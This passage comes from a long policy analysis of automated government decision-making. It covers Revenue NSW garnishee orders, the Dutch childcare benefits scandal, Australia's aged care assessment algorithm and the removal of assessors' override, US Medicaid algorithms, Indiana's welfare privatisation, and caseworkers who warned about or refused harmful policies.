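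Under the Fines Act, the head of the agency or a delegate "may" make an order, and "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement. Software can check whether a deadline has passed, but the lawyers who examined the scheme agreed that a person has to be the one who is satisfied. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW case study* (2021) includes an opinion by barristers James Emmett and Myles Pulsford that the orders made between early 2016 and March 2019 were unlawful because no authorised person had done the reasoning the Act required or exercised the discretion.

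In March 2019 the agency added an official to the process. The official received a single summary covering all the debtors selected that day, typically thousands, with a traffic light for each criterion. The software had already used the same criteria to select the debtors, so the lights were almost always green, and the official then approved the whole batch. The agency believed this removed any legal doubt and did not take legal advice until 2022.

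Whether it removed the doubt depended on how much choice the Act left. A separate section provides that enforcement "is to be taken" once certain conditions are met. Emmett eventually preferred, with real hesitation, a reading that still let the official decide to do nothing. He also thought the official had to consider the alternatives of seizing property or placing a charge on land. The state's Solicitor General thought that enforcement was compulsory and that officials did not have to compare the methods each time. On the Solicitor General's reading, the official has little to weigh and can lawfully approve many orders together, as long as they actually think about the decision rather than rubber-stamp the list.

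The NSW Ombudsman adopted the Solicitor General's opinion while accepting that there were reasonable arguments both ways and that only a court or Parliament could settle the matter. He found that the agency's conduct was contrary to law until March 2019. He found its conduct over the next three years "wrong" because the system did not give officials a clear and complete basis for deciding. He made no adverse finding about the period after March 2022, by which time the agency had rewritten the summary to explain each light and to remind officials that they did not have to issue the orders. The NSW Government announced that the agency would carry out all his recommendations.

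He had one reservation about the Solicitor General's reasoning, which rested partly on the claim that, with so many cases to decide, Parliament was unlikely to have wanted officials to compare the options in each one. The agency had so many cases because it had automated the process, at volumes that the technology of 1996 could not have produced. The argument works only if these decisions would be numerous even without automation. Otherwise an agency could reduce its duty to think about each case by automating more of them.

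Most of the improvement for debtors came before the agency added an official to the process. In August 2016 the agency began telling banks to leave a minimum amount in each account, at first A$447.70. It also stopped charging A$65 for every repeated order and told staff to consider the circumstances of people who asked for refunds. Complaints that the Ombudsman could act on fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 96 in 2017–18, although the agency was issuing more orders than before. In September 2018 the agency added a machine-learning model, trained on past refund decisions, to exclude people who were probably vulnerable, and complaints fell to 40 that year. Several things changed at once, so the figures don't show how much the minimum balance contributed. But a fixed rule that protected everyone's money for groceries probably did more good than having an official look at a screen of green lights.

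### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials handling files by hand applied a rule at least as harsh as any in the Australian software. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020) is the report of a committee of the lower house of the Dutch parliament that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath about the childcare benefit. The benefit has covered part of parents' childcare costs since 2005. The tax authority's benefits office paid first and, in the early years, checked only afterwards, sometimes five years later.

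If the office found a shortcoming, such as a parent's failure to pay the full contribution, it set the benefit at nil and demanded all of it back. The Dutch called this the "all-or-nothing" approach. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers €8,000, and the parents can prove that they paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. A proportional rule might pay 80% of the €9,500 that the childcare provider received, which comes to €7,600, and the parents would owe €400. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would owe the full €8,000.

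If officials thought the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused them a personal repayment plan. The parents then had to clear the debt in 24 equal instalments, about €333 a month in this example, and those who could not pay risked losing their car or home. According to notes the responsible minister received in 2019, officials had turned down about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan on this ground, often without a second person looking at the case. A common reason was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late.

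A self-learning model selected applications for extra checks, but staff did those checks by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. In other cases, officials who suspected a childcare agency of fraud stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it, sometimes before investigating any of them individually. Officials were under pressure to save money. After a gang had claimed benefits using false addresses, the finance ministry gave the office €25 million for extra supervision, and managers had to earn that sum back every year by paying out less in undue benefits.

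The Tweede Kamer committee blamed the legislature for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, but it also concluded that the law did not require the office to apply it so strictly. The office had asked the courts to confirm its strict reading, and for years administrative judges did, explaining away general principles of good administration that could have protected parents. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing approach by reinterpreting the existing legislation, which means officials and judges could have considered whether the consequences were proportionate much earlier.

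In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry told their minister that full repayment felt like a very heavy penalty for parents who had responded to advertisements for "free childcare" without knowing it was not allowed. In late 2014, the junior finance minister had doubts about the approach but did not push through a change. People were involved at every stage, but this gave parents little protection, because an official who believes the law requires full repayment has no reason to ask whether the result is fair.

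A second parliamentary inquiry examined Dutch fraud policy more widely and delivered its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law"), in February 2024 (letter published as Tweede Kamer, *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*, 2024). The inquiry's chair, Van Nispen, said in debate that this description applied to the legislature, the government and the courts (Tweede Kamer, *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*). The inquiry also concluded that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. Eight months later, Stultiens reminded the prime minister of this conclusion and asked why prevention was taking so long (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2024).

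### What a hardship clause does

A hardship clause lets an agency depart from rules it must otherwise follow when a case is unforeseen or distressing. An official who sees that the standard rule would ruin a family then has the legal power to do something else. In the example above, the benefits office could have asked for €400, or for nothing.

In 2004 the Dutch Council of State, which advises on bills as well as judging cases, recommended a hardship clause for the new benefits law. The Tweede Kamer committee recounts that the cabinet refused because the office would have to process so many payments that it needed to work like a machine, and exceptions would disrupt it. Members of parliament considered adding a clause themselves but did not. Legislators therefore left discretion out of the law to suit an existing plan for mass processing.

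The cabinet had a point about the cost of a hardship clause, since somebody has to read every plea. Two officials may also answer the same plea differently, and families who don't know about the clause may never ask. A clause for exceptional cases also isn't a good way to repair a rule that is harsh in ordinary ones. If thousands of parents make small mistakes in their paperwork, a proportional repayment rule helps all of them without anyone having to plead. The Dutch government has since promised that, under its drafting instructions, drafters will consider for each new bill whether a hardship clause or some other mechanism is the right protection against harsh results. Members of parliament cite this promise in Rijksoverheid's *Beantwoording vragen inbreng schriftelijk overleg menselijke maat* (2023). The government has also considered letting officials, and ultimately judges, test a result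 for proportionality even where a statute leaves no choice.

A clause allowing discretion would not have helped the Australian job seekers, because the word "may" already gave decision-makers that discretion. It went unused because neither the software nor the delegates' routine included a point at which to decide. Dutch parents lost it through the law, first when legislators left out the clause and then when officials and judges read the remaining text as leaving no choice. An agency can find the Australian kind of loss by comparing its software with the statute, line by line, whenever either changes. In April 2022 that comparison would have exposed the automatic cancellations. A month earlier the same software would have passed, because the Act still used the word "must". Under that wording, someone in the Penalty Zone who slept through a morning appointment and came in that afternoon could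 lawfully lose four weeks' money.

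## Assessing individual need: care algorithms that assessors cannot overrule

Deciding how much help a frail person needs at home takes both fact-finding and judgement. A nurse can establish whether a man can climb out of the bath, but then has to judge whether he needs help every morning or only twice a week. Since 1 November 2025, Australia has relied on an algorithm for that judgement when people apply for government-funded care at home. Neither the assessor who interviews the person nor the delegate who makes the formal decision can change the result.

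### From answers to a funding level

The programme is called Support at Home, and the algorithm is part of its Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. An assessor visits or telephones the older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances. The assessor can also use any of 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory, mobility or continence. The algorithm is rules-based, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The aged care news site HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department insists it is not artificial intelligence.

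The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers of calculation. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone harder to care for than others with the same abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas whose weights come from statistical analysis of data). The result is one of eight levels of Support at Home funding, a place in a separate programme for people with lighter needs, or a finding that the person is not eligible for continuing help at home.

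A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. The target waits range from one month to seven or eight, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee. The median time for the whole process, from application to first continuing service, was 347 days.

The order of the layers matters. Suppose a man with dementia can still wash and dress himself but leaves the gas on and gets lost on the way to the shops. The Inspector-General argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical independence at the start, so it may steer him towards the lower levels before his dementia counts at all. She also argues that it skips a needs assessment, which would work out what help he requires, which services would provide it and what they cost. The IAT goes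 directly from his answers to a level of funding, and he then has to fit his care to the money.

### How the override disappeared

The department had planned to let assessors correct results like this. In its May 2025 guide, it told assessors they could accept or adjust the outcome, and the software had buttons for doing so. On 31 October, the day before the programme started, the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual. Assessors could now override the algorithm only to recommend a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4.

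An assessor who thinks level 3 is too little for the man with dementia to live safely at home can therefore recommend a nursing home, but not more help at home. The Inspector-General has heard of people who got so little funding that they felt they had to enter residential care.

The department gave a legal reason for the change. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 lets delegates decide a person's level, but they must follow the Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules sets the criteria for each level. The department concluded that a delegate could lawfully approve only the level the algorithm produced. It withheld legal advice when it released its papers, so outsiders cannot tell how firm that advice was.

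If the department read the Rules correctly, the legislation gave delegates no choice, and an override button would have encouraged them to break the law. That differs from the cancelled payments of Australian job seekers, where the Act gave delegates a choice and the software removed it. But the Rules are delegated legislation, which the government makes itself, so it could have included a discretion when it designed the scheme.

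The department also wanted consistency. It prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ the assessors. If anyone objected that it was "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", the department would reply that assessors would still use their judgement in completing the questionnaire and choosing the tests. Assessors would not be allowed to override the algorithm for First Nations people either, but should consider tests designed to be culturally appropriate. The department would monitor use of the override button and raise any misuse with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

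HelloCare (2026) reports that there was no public consultation about the change and that a member of the working group that helped design the tool called the result a betrayal of the group's intentions.

### What a review can change

Someone who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to review it. A delegate who finds an error can also request a correction within 42 days of the decision.

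These routes help when an answer is wrong. If the assessor recorded that a woman showers without help, her daughter can explain that her mother stands under the water until someone tells her to wash. Correcting the answer may produce a higher level. But the reviewer presumably has to apply the same Rules as the delegate, so if all the answers are accurate, the reviewer has nothing to correct, even when the level does not cover the care she needs.

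Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, gives figures for the first seven months or so. People made 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year, which is roughly ten times as many a month. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while 215 people had withdrawn their requests and another 102 requests had no legal standing. (These figures leave 65 cases unexplained.)

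The department therefore changed 59% of the decisions that it either affirmed or altered. That is a high proportion, but it is weak evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, and the department may have changed many of these decisions because an assessor had entered something incorrectly. The figures also leave out people who accepted a bad result because they were too ill to contest it or didn't know they could. The rise in requests is also hard to interpret, because a new scheme with a lot of bad publicity would probably have attracted more requests anyway.

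### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating automated aged care assessments in April 2026 after receiving complaints. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and review.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how particular answers led to particular results. He recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate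 or not in the older person's best interests.

He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. Under the first, people affected by automated decisions should have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms. The second was to set up a body to monitor and audit such decisions, which a single department could hardly have done alone.

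The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had told colleagues in an email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black-box model. Both were probably right, because anyone who has regression equations can work through them by hand, unlike the model behind an AI agent, but people outside the department did not have them. On 6 October 2026, three weeks before the Ombudsman reported, the department published information about the funding algorithm. He welcomed the publication but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

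The Ombudsman's finding is about how the department ran the system. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The finding would stand even if nearly every result were right, because the department would still have no remedy at the time of assessment for people whose results were wrong.

### The department's case

The department makes a serious argument that aged care money is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and fairly. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for a continuing Support at Home place. Suppose assessors in one town regularly raise people by a level out of sympathy, while assessors in the next town stick to the criteria. If the budget is fixed, people in the second town wait longer so that people in the first can have more, even though nobody has decided that the second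 town's needs are smaller. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that other Australian programmes, including Robodebt, have automated decisions in the hope of making them fairer and more consistent than human judgement.

The algorithm always assigns the same level to two people with the same answers, but two people with the same needs can get different levels because assessors may record those needs differently. One assessor might record that a man "can" dress himself, and another that he can't do it safely.

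The savings are uncertain too. The Inspector-General puts the public cost of residential care at about A$123,000 per person a year, compared with about A$30,000 for help at home. Each person who moves into residential care a year early because their level was too low therefore costs the government about A$93,000 more. Nobody has published a count of these people, and her evidence comes largely from media coverage and what people have told her office.

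As evidence that the algorithm works, the department cites 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to revise the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The department's papers suggest that the 2023 trial was not meant to test whether the classification system could do without a human decision-maker. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 assessments to provide data for designing the system. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed whether the data were good enough for that purpose. It did not review the modelling, and it ruled out of scope whether the system would perform well enough to do without a human decision-maker. It was mainly considering a system that would run for a year alongside funding decisions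 made by humans, and it called such a period prudent for any classification system meant for funding. It also found that assessors had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of the tests' importance.

This helps reconcile the 22,000 trials with Senate hearing evidence, reported by Liao, that the algorithm was never trialled before launch. Assessors had tried out the questions and analysts had used the answers to build the algorithm, which is different from giving real people their results and checking whether the care was enough. The 2024–25 assessments come closer to a trial run, but Support at Home did not yet exist, so those assessments could not show how people managed on its funding levels.

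Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes the same complaint more broadly, saying that there are no studies of how well integrated assessments predict the services people need or what happens to them. It adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, someone who took all 11 would get entirely accurate results only 57% of the time. In practice most people take only some of the tests, and a small error in one may not change the funding level. Somebody should therefore measure the accuracy of the final result directly, because the accuracy of the separate tests does not determine it.

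No such measurement is public. SBS quotes the health policy researcher Hal Swerissen, who estimated an error rate within 1% and called that conservative. In 200,000 assessments, 1% would be 2,000 people. He also said that near the top of the scale, someone placed one level too low misses four hours of care a week.

Overrides would have produced some of the missing evidence, because the software prompted assessors to give a reason for each one. The department could have looked for patterns in the reasons and compared how people fared after an override with how similar people fared without one. Assessors would sometimes have been wrong, and the records would have helped to show that too.

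### Two proposals for restoring judgement

In June 2026 the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the override. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) describes it as potentially one of the more consequential reversals of the government's aged care reforms. The bill would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result if they thought it was wrong in their clinical judgement. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 the right to a reassessment if they believed the algorithm had made a mistake.

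The Senate passed the bill on 2 July. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from the Nationals, an opposition party, says that everyone except the governing Labor Party supported it. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In late October, the law still gave assessors no power to replace the algorithm's result.

On the day of the Senate vote, the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, announced a different solution. Assessment organisations would be able to escalate a case to the head of the department if the IAT had not captured a person's needs. This route is for exceptional circumstances, and the government expects it to open in January 2027. When the Ombudsman recommended a wider power for delegates, the department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its escalation plan.

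The plan has some advantages over a general override. One office would decide all the unusual cases, so it could treat them consistently and spot recurring problems. A generous assessor would also find it harder to raise everyone's level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called the plan "a sensible approach", though it wanted more detail about appeals. But a frail person would have to wait for a decision from officials in Canberra who had never met them. The Inspector-General thought the plan fell well short of an override and wanted assessors to have one by the end of 2026. She pointed out that Australia trusts clinicians to decide who needs support in other public programmes, including care for chronic diseases.

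In November the Senate committee that had received her submission published an interim report. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The government has announced an independent review of both the funding and priority algorithms and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027. If the review compares the levels the algorithm assigned with those clinicians would have given the same people, it could provide the figures that the Ombudsman did not have.

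### Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas made a similar change a decade earlier. Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers to visit elderly and disabled people at home. Nurses from the state's Department of Human Services used to interview each person and use their own judgement to set the number of hours of care. In 2016 the department kept the interviews but began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours that the nurses could no longer adjust.

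The journalist Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. The new system cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Lawyers for people in her position eventually obtained the algorithm, checked its calculations, and found that a software company had installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. A separate coding error produced wrong results for hundreds of people with cerebral palsy, mostly giving them too few hours.

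The state defended the algorithm much as Australia's health department does, arguing that nurses had been subjective and that the same answers should lead to the same hours. But the errors were consistent too, so everyone whose diagnosis the software mishandled was exposed to the same mistake. When a woman who could not get out of bed alone lost 24 hours of help a week, a nurse could have seen that something was wrong without finding the faulty code.

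Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and several other people sued in a state court. They described going without food and sitting in soiled clothes when no carer was there. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the department from using the algorithm to cut their hours. The department had probably broken the law on making rules, because its public notice had not mentioned that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In 2018 the trial judge ruled the change invalid for the same reason. The case concerned how the state had adopted the algorithm, so, as in the Australian investigation, nobody had to decide how often it was wrong.

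Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. After a federal court ordered disclosure in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, experts found that the state had built the formula from unreliable data. In 2016 the judge ruled that the budgets were arbitrary enough to violate the constitutional right to due process.

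### Needs the designers did not foresee

Publishing an algorithm and testing its code would catch errors like the ones in Arkansas. But even software that works as intended can miss needs, because a questionnaire can record only what its questions cover. Lecher describes an Arkansas assessor who answered a question about foot problems by saying there were none, because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but it made the person look healthier than someone with a sore foot.

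People with motor neurone disease faced a similar problem in Australia. The disease can take away a person's ability to walk, swallow and breathe within months, so an assessment of what they can do today will miss how soon they may need constant help. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, raised one such case in parliament and described his growing concern that assessors could not override the result (*Senate Speech*). In April 2026 the patients' organisation MND Australia called for an inquiry into the algorithm itself as well as the department's handling of complaints (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). On 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease.

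Once the designers of a questionnaire know about a gap, they can fix it in this way for everyone with the same condition, including people whose assessor would not have thought to use an override. But the department took seven months to respond to a well-known disease whose patients had a national organisation to speak for them. It may take much longer to hear about a rarer illness, or about a combination of ordinary problems, such as poor eyesight, a steep staircase and a husband who has just gone into hospital.

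An assessor with an override could deal with such a case on the day if they noticed it, which depends on how they do the assessment. The Inspector-General objects to the system's reliance on telephone assessments because they give the assessor little chance to see how someone copes at home. The man with dementia may truthfully say over the telephone that he cooks for himself every night, but an assessor who visited him might see burnt saucepans in the kitchen.

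## What caseworkers did besides deciding

An assessor who sees burnt saucepans in the kitchen of a man with dementia can record them. She can also ring his daughter, explain which services he could apply for, warn her manager that telephone assessments are missing people like him, and refuse to sign off an assessment she thinks is unsafe. A flow chart of how the agency sets his funding would not show these other tasks, so an agency could replace her with software and believe it had only automated a calculation.

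### Help with claims in Indiana

The best measurements of the value of such help come from Indiana, which removed local caseworkers but left the benefit rules and the final decisions with the state. In December 2006 it gave IBM a ten-year, US$1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for food assistance, cash assistance for poor families, and Medicaid. State officials wanted to cut costs and fraud. They distrusted personal relationships between caseworkers and claimants, with some reason, since one caseworker had conspired with church members to take US$62,000 in benefits.

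*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how the work changed. Each family used to have a caseworker who met them and guided them through the whole application. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees then moved to IBM's call centres, where a computer queued the tasks and claimants spoke to someone different every time they rang. Without steady guidance, people made more mistakes on their forms. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the rejection notices never identified it. By early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and she lost her benefits even though she rang the call centre to explain. A caseworker who knew her could have moved the interview without deciding what she was entitled to.

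IBM took over 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state stopped the expansion in January 2009 because the system was performing badly, which left 33 of Indiana's 92 counties with their caseworkers. Those counties give an idea of what would have happened in the others without IBM. The recession was pushing up claims everywhere, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 people on food assistance. A year later there are 1,200 in the county that kept its caseworkers and 1,020 in the county that lost them. Enrolment has risen in both, but the second county has 15% fewer recipients than it would have had if enrolment had grown as much as in the first.

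This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on enrolment in the two groups of counties being likely to have moved in parallel without IBM. The groups don't have to be alike, and IBM's counties were poorer and more rural. Wu and Meyer found that food assistance had moved in parallel for 18 years beforehand, and that each wave of counties departed from the pattern just as IBM took over. Unemployment followed similar paths in both groups during the recession. They also checked programmes that IBM did not run. Social Security and Medicare enrolment barely changed. Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2% to 3%, perhaps because people no longer had a caseworker to tell them about it.

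| Programme | Time between renewals | Effect on enrolment after one year | Effect four years after IBM's system ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash assistance | 6 months | 24% lower | None |
| Food assistance | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower, but not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

The losses were largest where people had to renew most often. Cash recipients also had to report every change in income. The same pattern appeared among people who had been receiving all three benefits, whose enrolment over three years fell by 11.5% for cash, 4.2% for food and hardly at all for Medicaid. The procedures therefore explain most of the difference, even though cash recipients were poorer than Medicaid recipients on average and might have coped less well with paperwork.

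The system discouraged different people at different stages. New recipients of food assistance in IBM's counties had incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison would predict, which suggests that better-off applicants were giving up. At renewal, needier people dropped out. Those leaving food assistance had incomes 7.9% lower than expected, were more likely to be disabled, and had been receiving it for longer. Indiana's rate of overpayment also fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people who gave up were probably not entitled to the money. A defender of the reform could fairly count that in its favour, but it is hard to defend the loss of disabled people who had qualified before.

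Wu and Meyer measured the combined effect of losing a personal caseworker, jammed telephone lines, lost documents and harsher treatment of errors. A well-run call centre would probably have done less damage. Food assistance enrolment began to recover around mid-2009, when the state made IBM agree to a plan of corrections. That was before the state cancelled the contract in December and brought back more face-to-face help. Still, a caseworker is useful partly because she can make up for other failures, for example by asking for a missing payslip instead of closing the case.

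### Warnings from staff

Caseworkers also tend to see the results of a bad rule before anyone else in the agency. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk about Robodebt, which calculated debts from averaged annual income. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her complaint that staff were being told to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she considered fraud. She also wrote that staff "should not be the ones stealing from our customers", and a minister later praised those words in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Her warnings were still unheeded when she retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times, and the department kept averaging incomes for more than two years afterwards.

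Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions inside the agency until 2017, told the Royal Commission that there was "no rationale" for how the debts came up. The files no longer contained the explanation that the debt team used to supply. Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that staff who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended. The software was indeed applying the rule its designers had given it, but the staff were objecting to the rule itself.

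Warnings from more senior officials were not much more effective. Before the scheme started, an official named Kimber drafted an email stating that existing law did not support it, but the final version was worded more softly. An official at Social Services told the Royal Commission she had planned to pass on legal advice "when the time is right" (The New Daily, 2023). Elizabeth Bundy, whose internal review staff at Human Services heard appeals against these debts, admitted that she had never read the 2017 tribunal ruling that the debts were legally unenforceable (The New Daily, 2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined how the head of Human Services had raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief counsel in 2018. The scheme continued until November 2019.

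The Dutch benefits office employed Sandra Palmen, its technical coordinator, to keep it within the law. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled against the office over how it stopped benefits, a separate practice from its demands for full repayment. Since 2006 the office had been stopping benefits on suspicion and only then asking parents for information, and parents often had to do without childcare while they waited, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022). In a March 2017 memo, Palmen concluded that the office had unlawfully stopped the benefits of about 300 parents and should compensate them. Some of the parents' objections had gone unanswered for more than two years.

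At an away day on 14 March, her managers agreed to look at how the office made these decisions, set up a working group on compensation and talk to a lawyer representing some of the parents, according to the Tweede Kamer. But PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo Palmen’* (2021) includes a later official's recollection that the office had rejected her proposal to end the case. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that nobody acted on her advice.

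Dozens of officials dealt with the committee advising the government on the affair, but none gave it the memo. The official responsible for contact with the committee learned of the memo only in March 2020, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer. Two senior officials had attended a 2019 meeting where the memo was discussed, but could not remember it when members of parliament questioned them, the Curaçao Chronicle reports. The accountancy firm PwC eventually had to interview 38 current and former staff and ministers to reconstruct what had happened to the memo.

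Australia's aged care assessors still talk to older people and help them plan their care, but assessors' objections do not change the funding level. During trials, assessors told the health department that they valued the questionnaire's spaces for free text. Officials told a Senate hearing, described in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, that the algorithm ignores what assessors write there, though the notes help them write a support plan. The officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

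HelloCare describes a woman with vascular dementia who needed round-the-clock care but whom the tool classed as having no impairment. Some assessors have resigned rather than approve results they thought harmful, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, two experienced assessors told Egan (2026) that they left because of corner-cutting, poor training and unrealistic workloads. Those complaints also matter because the algorithm depends on what a rushed assessor enters.

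Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told reporters she felt "fury" at what it had become, according to Open Forum. The group had meant it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. When complaints reached the press, the department answered that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports the reply of Monique Ryan, an independent MP, that an assessor can enter everything correctly and still get the wrong level. In June 2026, after more than 100 federal parliamentarians had signed a letter calling for change, the government gave assessors more scope to correct mistakes in finished assessments. If the corrected answers produce a different level, the assessor's manager chooses between the two. This did not meet Ryan's objection, which was about assessments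 that had no mistakes to correct.

### Refusing to take part

An official whose warnings are ignored can still refuse to do the work. A policy that harms hundreds of thousands of people ordinarily needs many staff to check files, approve debts, send letters and answer the telephone. Any of them can refuse, delay or quietly do the job properly, and this matters even if only some of them do it. If an officer can process 200 files a year, 20,000 files require 100 officers. If ten of them refuse to raise debts they believe are false, 2,000 files go unprocessed, and managers have to persuade, discipline or replace them. When software sends out 20,000 letters a week, those ten officers have very little work they can refuse to do.

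The argument assumes only that officials differ, not that they are especially good people. Among 100 officers there will probably be somebody like Taylor. A program applies the same rule in every case, and the few people who write and approve it may all have the same reasons for wanting it to go ahead.

Other agencies can withhold cooperation too. Robodebt could not run without the tax office's data, so the tax office had far more power over the scheme than any compliance officer. In July 2017 the tax office's director of data management, Tyson Fawcett, told Human Services to agree to an urgent meeting about how it was using the data or "cease and desist", according to The New Daily (2022). The scheme continued for more than two years after that. Fawcett accepted that the tax office had played a "passive" part and said he had been essentially unaware of how the data was being used until the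 media took up the issue.

The history of these schemes suggests that staff refusal is not a reliable safeguard. It is unclear how many Australian officers refused to raise averaged debts, but most must have complied, because averaging grew rapidly while staff were still handling the cases by hand. Dutch officials rejected most requests for personal repayment plans, though no computer made them do so. Wu and Meyer report that Indiana call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended rejecting applications early to make their own figures look better. Staff may comply because they believe the lawyers have approved a policy, see only a small part of it, or need the job. Those who object most strongly often leave, as Taylor and some of the aged care assessors did, so the agency has fewer people likely to warn it.

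Refusal can also block good policies. The Boston housing staff who got around a desegregation rule were withholding their cooperation too.

So caseworkers can resist a harmful policy, and their presence means that somebody inside the agency knows what is going wrong, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy will fail. Whether their knowledge helps seems to depend on whether anyone has to respond to it. Taylor's managers could tell her that the system was working and do nothing more. The department could also carry on after losing at the tribunal. But when Deanna Amato sued, the government had to answer to a judge, and it conceded in 2019, although averaging was no less lawful then than when Taylor complained.

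A duty to reply would not be enough, because an agency could meet it by answering "working as intended." Whoever answers has to address the evidence and have the power to stop the process, and somebody outside the chain of command has to be able to check the answer. Palmen's memo made a clear legal argument and reached a working group, but the office could still decline to pay the parents without justifying that to anyone outside. Agencies without caseworkers can try to learn from claimants' complaints, but a claimant usually knows only that her own debt is wrong, while an officer who has handled a few hundred files can tell that many of them contain the same mistake.

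## When human judgement improves decisions and when it does not

Inquiries look into failures, so the automated systems described so far are among the worst. They show that taking away officials' judgement can do serious harm, but they cannot show how much harm officials do when they keep it. Researchers have to study people who still have plenty of discretion to find that out, and some of the results are bad.

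### How much depends on who decides

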